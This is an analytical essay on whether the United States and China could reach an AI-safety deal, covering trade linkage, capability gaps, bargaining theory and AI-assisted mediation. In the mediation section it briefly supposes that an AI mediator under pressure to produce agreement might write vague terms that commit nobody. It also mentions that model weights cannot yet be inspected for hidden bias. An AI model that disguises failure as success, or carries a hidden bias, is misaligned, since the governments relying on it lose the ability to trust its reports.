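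MacCarthy proposes a more modest shared benefit. Independent auditors would test models from both countries for the risks of cyberattacks, bioweapons and loss of control, and certified models could be sold in either market. Otherwise, he expects each country to ban the other's models. American companies would lose a lot from a ban, because Chinese open models account for more than a third of business use on OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many models. Certification would bring China customers, but it would help American companies abroad only if Beijing, which has not approved any American models, opened its market. MacCarthy also reports that China was moving toward requiring its most capable models to be closed. If that is right, Beijing might find a joint rule on open weights easier to accept than its support for open source suggests.

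### Can trade pay for restraint?

Linking a freeze to trade concessions could open a zone for a deal that Beijing would otherwise refuse. In a hypothetical case, both governments see a 15 percent chance of disaster, and the United States expects to win 80 percent of the control in a race while China expects to win 50 percent. A freeze that kept 80 percent of the control in American hands would then be worth 0.81 more to Washington than a race, but 0.33 less to Beijing. Relief from American tariffs and other trade restrictions could make up Beijing's loss, though any values assigned to that relief here would be invented.

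| Terms | Gain to the United States | Gain to China |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze that preserves the US lead | +0.81 | −0.33 |
| Trade relief for China | −0.40 | +0.50 |
| Both together | +0.41 | +0.17 |

Beijing would refuse the freeze on its own and Washington would refuse the trade relief on its own, but both should accept them as a package. Any relief would work if China gained more than 0.33 from it and the United States lost less than 0.81.

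Chips are an awkward way to compensate China for a freeze. If extra chips moved 10 percent of the control from the United States to China, China would gain 0.36 and the United States would lose 0.36. That gain would just offset Beijing's loss from the freeze, but the chips would also make it easier for China to break out. Tariff cuts are better suited to a bargain, because consumers and exporters in both countries can gain from them. Beijing could also guarantee supplies of rare earths, the metals that manufacturers need for magnets in cars and missiles. China refines most of the world's supply and restricted exports in 2025 in response to American tariffs. A secure supply would offset some of what Washington gives up in the package.

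American officials disagree about whether to bargain over chip controls. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told The Wire China (*Walling Off China*, 2025) that strong chip controls "should not be up for negotiation", while the second Trump administration has used them in trade talks. The National Interest's *Washington's Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China's Growing Strength* (2025) argued that Trump got little in return for agreeing to sell newer chips, and that China didn't want them. If so, offering chips like the H200 would win few concessions. Beijing has asked for looser controls on high-bandwidth memory, which it would probably value more.

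Linkage can also use threats. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that China won't accept a slowdown that leaves it permanently second, and that Washington must be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to get a mutual deal. A credible threat to slow China down would lower what Beijing expects from a race, and therefore what it demands in a deal. But Beijing could retaliate by cutting off rare earths. Each government would then make the no-agreement outcome worse for the other, as with sabotage, though with less risk of war.

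A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *US-China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty*, suggests replacing America's one-sided chip controls with limits on computing power that apply equally to both countries. Beijing would get rid of controls it resents, and Washington would get a way to enforce safety rules in China. But Washington values the current controls because they are unequal.

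In her September 2026 Bloomberg column, Thorbecke argues that AI safety should stay out of trade bargaining altogether: "Existential risks can't become bargaining chips." She wants the talks to aim for visibility, so that each country knows what the other fears and is doing about it. A commentator linked to China's state broadcaster had warned that safety talks could become another way to contain China, and mixing them with chip controls would confirm that suspicion. MacCarthy and Schonander, in *How the US and China Can Cooperate to Reduce Urgent AI Risks*, also want technical experts to discuss safety separately from export controls.

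Trade disputes can spill over into AI talks. On 9 September, China's commerce ministry said it was willing to hold an AI dialogue on equal terms, but threatened countermeasures if Washington used the distillation accusations to suppress Chinese companies, according to National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation*. Linkage can also delay safety measures, because a government that learns it can exchange them for concessions has a reason to wait until it is offered some.

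Thorbecke's advice suits incident warnings and shared test methods. Both countries already want these, and a trade dispute could only endanger them. The advice is less helpful for a freeze, because Beijing would lose by accepting one without compensation. The governments could protect the channel for incident warnings from trade disputes and still bargain over limits as part of a larger package.

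### Does a narrowing gap help?

In Roussel and colleagues' model, a smaller gap makes a pause easier to agree on and easier to keep. The table shows how bad losing control must be, compared with the value of winning safely, for states to agree on a pause and keep it. It uses the model's formula with a winner's advantage of 1 and technological uncertainty of 0.1, and assumes that a pause lowers each state's payoff by 0.2, a loss that a state avoids if it breaks the pause.

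| Capability gap | Both prefer a pause to a race if the harm is at least | Neither would break the pause if the harm is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.21 | 7.1 |
| 0.1 | 1.06 | 4.9 |
| None | 0.83 | 3.2 |

The follower is harder to satisfy than the leader, because a pause leaves it behind. As it catches up, it loses less from a pause, but the harm must be greater for the leader to keep to one. With a gap of 0.1, the leader would keep to the pause if the harm were at least 1.8, but with no gap it would need 3.2. A narrowing gap therefore helps if both governments are equally worried. But if Beijing put the harm at 5 and Washington put it at 2, a pause would hold with a gap of 0.1 and fail once China had caught up.

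In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader takes fewer precautions when it knows its rival is close behind. That makes the race worse for both, so a deal becomes more valuable, but staying ahead also becomes more urgent. A close follower also needs less time to overtake the leader in secret, so inspectors would have to work faster.

Much depends on how the two governments interpret the trend. If both concluded that the race was even, the range of acceptable splits at a 15 percent chance of disaster would widen from 13 to 42 percentage points. If Beijing instead expected to overtake the United States and win 70 percent of the control, while Washington still expected 80 percent, there would be no zone.

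The nuclear record gives some support to the hopeful view that parity could make agreement possible. In 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, the Soviet Union rejected an American plan for international control. The two countries first agreed to limit their long-range missiles in 1972, after the Soviet Union had roughly caught up. By then they also had satellites that could count missile silos, so parity may not be the only reason they agreed.

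AI could differ from nuclear weapons if a small lead can suddenly become a large one. Hendrycks and Khoja think a country whose AI systems took over AI research could leave its rival far behind even if it started only months ahead. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) doubts that such a lead would be easy to get, because the follower can steal or copy models and each further advance may take more computing power than the last. Military dominance might also require being many steps ahead. If the paper is right, parity should calm both governments, but on Hendrycks and Khoja's view near-parity is the most frightening position, because either country could still come to dominate the other.

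Brundage and Werner argued in April 2025 that Washington should negotiate before Beijing mobilized its industry for AI, because China could probably build an enormous data centre much faster than the United States could. The gap in AI between the two countries has not closed since then, but the warning was mainly about electricity and construction, where China still has the advantage.

### What could close a zone?

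A sudden lead can close a zone, especially if the country ahead keeps it secret. Suppose an American company made a breakthrough that raised the share of control Washington expected to win from 50 to 95 percent. At a 15 percent chance of disaster, Washington would then demand 72 percent in a deal. If Beijing knew about the breakthrough, it would accept almost anything, and a zone would remain. If Beijing didn't know, it would still demand 29 percent, and there would be no zone because the two demands would add up to just over 100 percent. Washington could try to explain its higher demand, but proving that the demand was justified might reveal the breakthrough, much as Japan could not explain its war plan to Russia in 1904.

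Spending can close a zone more gradually, because money already spent reduces what a government still has to spend to continue. Gan puts the cost of racing at 0.8. Once a country has paid 0.5 of this for chips and data centres, finishing the race costs only 0.3 more. In an even race with a 15 percent chance of disaster, the smallest share each country would accept then rises from 29 to 43 percent, which leaves a third of the original zone. If Washington expected to win 80 percent of the control and Beijing expected to win 50 percent, no zone would remain. A limit on data centres that neither country has started to build would avoid some of this problem, because both could still save the money.

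## How far can a better search for terms help?

If no zone of possible agreement exists, then by definition a better search for terms can't find a deal, as long as the issues and both sides' reservation values stay fixed. For example, if Washington and Beijing each need at least 58 percent of the control over the most powerful AI, no split suits both. Even a brilliant mediator, or an AI system that tried every percentage, couldn't find one.

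But negotiators can add issues. In the earlier example of linkage, Beijing would refuse a freeze alone but accept one that came with trade relief, so a search limited to freezes would correctly have found no deal. Each added issue multiplies the number of possible packages. Ten issues with three options each make 59,049 packages, far more than two delegations could discuss. A computer could score them all if it were given each government's preferences.

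Analysis can also correct a mistaken reservation value. The two governments that each demand 58 percent do so because both expect to win the race, and a zone would open if they learned that the race was even. The analysis would help by changing the reservation values, since no search can find terms in an empty zone. A zone that appears empty is therefore a good reason to stop only if the negotiators have considered the right issues and both governments have judged their alternatives well.

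### What if each side hides its minimum?

A zone of agreement may often exist, but neither side will reveal the least it would accept. If Washington knew that Beijing would settle for 29 percent of the control, it would offer only 29 percent. Each government therefore has a reason to overstate its minimum, and they can miss a good deal if both overstate too much.

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no bargaining procedure can fully solve this problem. They consider a seller with one object and a buyer who may want it, under these conditions:

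- Each knows its own value for the object but not the other's, and the two values are independent.
- Each value could fall anywhere in a continuous range, and the two ranges overlap, so neither side can be sure beforehand that a deal is possible.
- Both are risk-neutral.
- Each can refuse to take part if it expects to lose.
- No outsider adds money.

Under these conditions, no procedure produces a trade every time the buyer values the object more than the seller does. The proof covers haggling, sealed bids and mediation, because for any procedure one can imagine a broker who asks both sides for their true values and then makes the moves each would have made. An AI mediator is a broker of this kind, so the proof applies to it however intelligent it is.

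The difficulty is that getting honest answers requires a subsidy. Suppose each side's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Worthwhile trades then bring an average gain of 1/6 per meeting, counting meetings with no worthwhile trade as zero. A broker can get honest answers by giving each side the whole gain from any trade. But that pays the gain out twice, so an outsider has to contribute another 1/6 on average. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that no smaller subsidy is enough.

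### How narrow zones get missed

*Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (Chatterjee and Samuelson, 1983) studies a rule for such cases. The buyer and seller each submit a sealed offer. They trade only if the buyer's offer is at least as high as the seller's, and the price is the midpoint of the two offers.

Let s be the seller's value and b the buyer's, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. In the equilibrium where both use a linear formula, the seller asks for

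(2/3)s + 1/4

and the buyer offers

(2/3)b + 1/12.

They trade only if b exceeds s by at least 1/4. For example, a seller with a value of 0.4 asks for about 0.52, and a buyer with a value of 0.6 offers about 0.48. They fail to trade, although any price between 0.4 and 0.6 would have suited both.

A zone exists in 16 out of every 32 meetings, but the two sides trade in only 9, missing 44 percent of the deals worth making. The missed deals are the least valuable, so the two sides still capture 27/32, or 84 percent, of the possible gain. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that no other voluntary procedure does better on average in this example.

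The same formulas can apply to the two governments. Washington's smallest acceptable share of control replaces the seller's value, and the largest American share Beijing would tolerate replaces the buyer's. The table uses the minimums calculated earlier from Gan's payoffs, with a 15 percent chance of disaster. It also makes the artificial assumption that each government thinks the other's limit could be anywhere from 0 to 100 percent.

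| Washington's minimum | Beijing's minimum | Width of the zone | US share Washington asks for | US share Beijing offers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29% | 29% | 42 points | 44% | 56% | Deal at 50% |
| 58% | 29% | 13 points | 63% | 56% | No deal |
| 58% | 58% | None | 63% | 37% | No deal |

In the middle row, Washington expects to win 80 percent of the control and Beijing expects to win half, which is close to what officials say in public. Both governments would accept any American share from 58 to 71 percent, yet the talks fail just as they do when there is no zone of agreement.

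A mediator could instead propose one set of terms, ask each government privately for a yes or no, and announce the result only if both say yes. Neither government gains by lying, because its answer can't change the terms. In the example with values between 0 and 1, a proposal of 0.5 captures three-quarters of the possible gain. *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) shows that a fixed price can capture at least half of the gain if the seller's median value is below the buyer's.

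This method can find a narrow zone of agreement that sealed bids would miss. In the middle row, a proposed American share of 65 percent would succeed, but Washington would refuse an equal split, so the mediator has to guess well. Each government must also believe that the proposal is final, or it may refuse in the hope of a better one.

### Are governments like buyers and sellers?

The impossibility result holds only under certain conditions, and the two governments don't meet all of them. If each side's value can take only a few known levels, a single price may be enough. In an example from Myerson and Satterthwaite, the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3, so every worthwhile trade happens at a price of 2. Garratt and Pycia, in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, show that fully efficient trade is also possible if the parties are sufficiently averse to risk. Governments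 that fear a catastrophe might be averse enough, but they would still have to find a procedure that uses that aversion.

Other differences make a deal harder. The value of a pause to Washington depends partly on how dangerous AI is, and Beijing may know something about that. If Beijing suddenly offered generous terms, Washington might conclude that Chinese laboratories were in trouble and ask for more. Adding issues also gives each side more to hide. *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading* (Figueroa, 2026) extends the problem from one asset to two, which gives each side three private numbers instead of one.

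An outside subsidy has helped in other disputes. The United States gave Egypt and Israel billions of dollars in aid after they signed their 1979 peace treaty. Probably no one could do the same for the world's two largest economies.

Real bargainers also do worse than the theory requires, which leaves room for better methods. *The Efficiency of Real-World Bargaining* covers about 265,000 negotiations over used cars at American wholesale auctions. Between 17 and 24 percent of the pairs failed to trade even though some price would have suited both. Hidden values explain only part of this, and a better procedure might recover the rest. Car dealers negotiate often and over a single price, so governments bargaining over an unfamiliar technology could easily miss more deals.

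### What could AI assistance add?

If the zone is empty, a mediator helps most by saying so early or suggesting different issues. But mediators often have little reason to admit that they have found nothing. In the trial described in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026), for example, human mediators earned a bonus only if the two sides agreed. A diplomat or AI system under similar pressure might produce language so vague that both governments could sign it without committing to anything.

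If a government misjudges a zone that exists, it can use AI to check its own analysis without having to trust its rival. Digital Watch's *How AI Is Transforming Diplomacy and Conflict Management* (2026) reports an example from Nandita Balakrishnan of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank. A mentor once pointed her to a ten-year-old piece of data that contradicted her whole analysis, and she thinks AI could have found it. A similar check might reveal that an estimate of the American lead rested on weak evidence, but leaders and their intelligence agencies would have to trust the system enough to accept an unwelcome answer.

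A shared intermediary could go further. Each government could privately submit its estimate of the share of control it would win, and the intermediary would reveal only whether the two added up to more than 100 percent. If they did, both would learn that at least one of them was too optimistic. But each would probably assume it was the other, and each might inflate its estimate to look strong.

A deal that wouldn't hold needs stronger enforcement more than new wording. Search can still help by discarding terms that encourage cheating. In Gan's example of an even race, only about a sixth of the splits that both countries prefer to racing would hold despite the temptation to break out, so a system that looked only for acceptable terms could easily pick a deal that fails.

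*Treaty-Following AI* proposes a more direct remedy, in which governments would deploy AI agents that obey the treaties they have signed. This could make some promises easier to believe. But each country would have to verify how the other's agents worked, and a government planning a secret training run could give the job to human engineers or to agents not built to obey treaties.

AI can help most when good terms exist that nobody has thought of. Hale and Gratch tested this with an online dispute over a basketball jersey. The study had 164 people play the seller against a buyer run by a language model, and each pair argued over a refund, two bad reviews and apologies. Some pairs had an AI mediator, some had an untrained human mediator, and the rest had none.

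The AI mediator took 38 percent of its opportunities to suggest a trade-off, compared with 7 percent for the human mediators. In disputes with more room for trade-offs, it led to somewhat higher joint gains than human mediation, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Talks collapsed in 47 percent of cases with the AI mediator, 58 percent with a human and 54 percent with no mediator, but these differences could easily be due to chance.

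The trial differs greatly from diplomacy. The stakes were only a few dollars, and the mediators could see both sides' stated preferences, which Washington and Beijing would hide. The trial therefore tests whether AI can find trade-offs once it knows what people want. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) addresses the earlier step of learning what they want. It describes a system that interviews each side privately before the talks and writes a report for the mediator, though its test case was a conflict between roommates.

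Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes possible AI intermediaries secure enough to receive information too sensitive to disclose in negotiations. Each side would have an AI delegate, and the delegates would negotiate through a neutral system. The version on the forum LessWrong, *defense favoured coordination design sketches*, concedes that a party would sometimes benefit from misleading the mediator. According to Digital Watch, Charlie Posniak, who works on AI and diplomacy at Harvard's Belfer Center, also lists deliberate misrepresentation among the main technical problems.

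Both governments, including their intelligence agencies, would need to trust such a system before they told it their real minimums. Beijing would hardly trust a model from OpenAI, or Washington one from DeepSeek. Running an open-weight model on jointly guarded computers would avoid some of the problem, but nobody can yet inspect a model's weights and rule out a hidden bias. A leak could also weaken a government's bargaining position. In the table's even race, if Washington learned Beijing's minimum, it could push Beijing's share of the control from 50 percent down to 29.

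The governments could start with tasks that need less trust. An AI system could generate hundreds of packages of terms from public positions, and each government could score them privately on its own computers. Officials would then bring only the promising ones to the negotiations.

### How can negotiators recognize an empty zone?

Failed talks don't prove that no zone exists. Under the sealed-bid rule, the chance that a zone exists is one half before the two sides make their offers. If the offers fail to meet, the chance falls only to 7 in 23, or about 30 percent. The failure rules out a wide zone but not a narrow one. Real talks that break down before either side makes a specific offer are even weaker evidence that no zone exists.

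A better test is to give each government complete written terms and ask whether it would accept them if it were certain that the other would comply. If it says yes, the obstacle is trust or inspection. If it says no, negotiators can change one term at a time, such as the length of the deal, each country's share of computing power or the compensation. If the answer changes, they have found roughly where the zone begins. If a government still refuses after large changes to every important term, the most likely explanation is that the zone is empty. The treaty draft by Scher and colleagues could be a starting text. Officials could mark the articles they would refuse and say what would change their minds.

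Officials may also bluff when answering these questions. Former officials and researchers can ask the same questions in unofficial meetings, where an answer commits nobody, but the people they ask may not know what their own leaders would accept. A private yes-or-no procedure gives more reliable answers, but only about the terms the mediator proposes.

Public refusals are hard to interpret. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that in September Trump said the United States led China "by at least a year" and that he was "not looking to open it up". He might have been stating the least he would accept or making an opening demand. He might also have been wrong about the lead, which most measurements put at six to nine months. If he believes the larger figure, better information could lower what he asks for.

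Negotiators should also check which issues the two sides have discussed together. AI chips were among the most closely watched subjects before the November summit in Shenzhen, but CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* notes that neither Trump's opening remarks to Xi nor China's account of the meeting mentioned them. The leaders may have discussed chips privately. If not, they have yet to explore one of the most obvious trades.

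The answers will also go out of date. Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research, told CNA that Trump has less room to deliver on his promises since the midterm elections, so Beijing may now refuse an offer it would have accepted in October. A serious AI incident could make the governments more willing to accept terms they had already rejected, and negotiators would then have good reason to ask both again.
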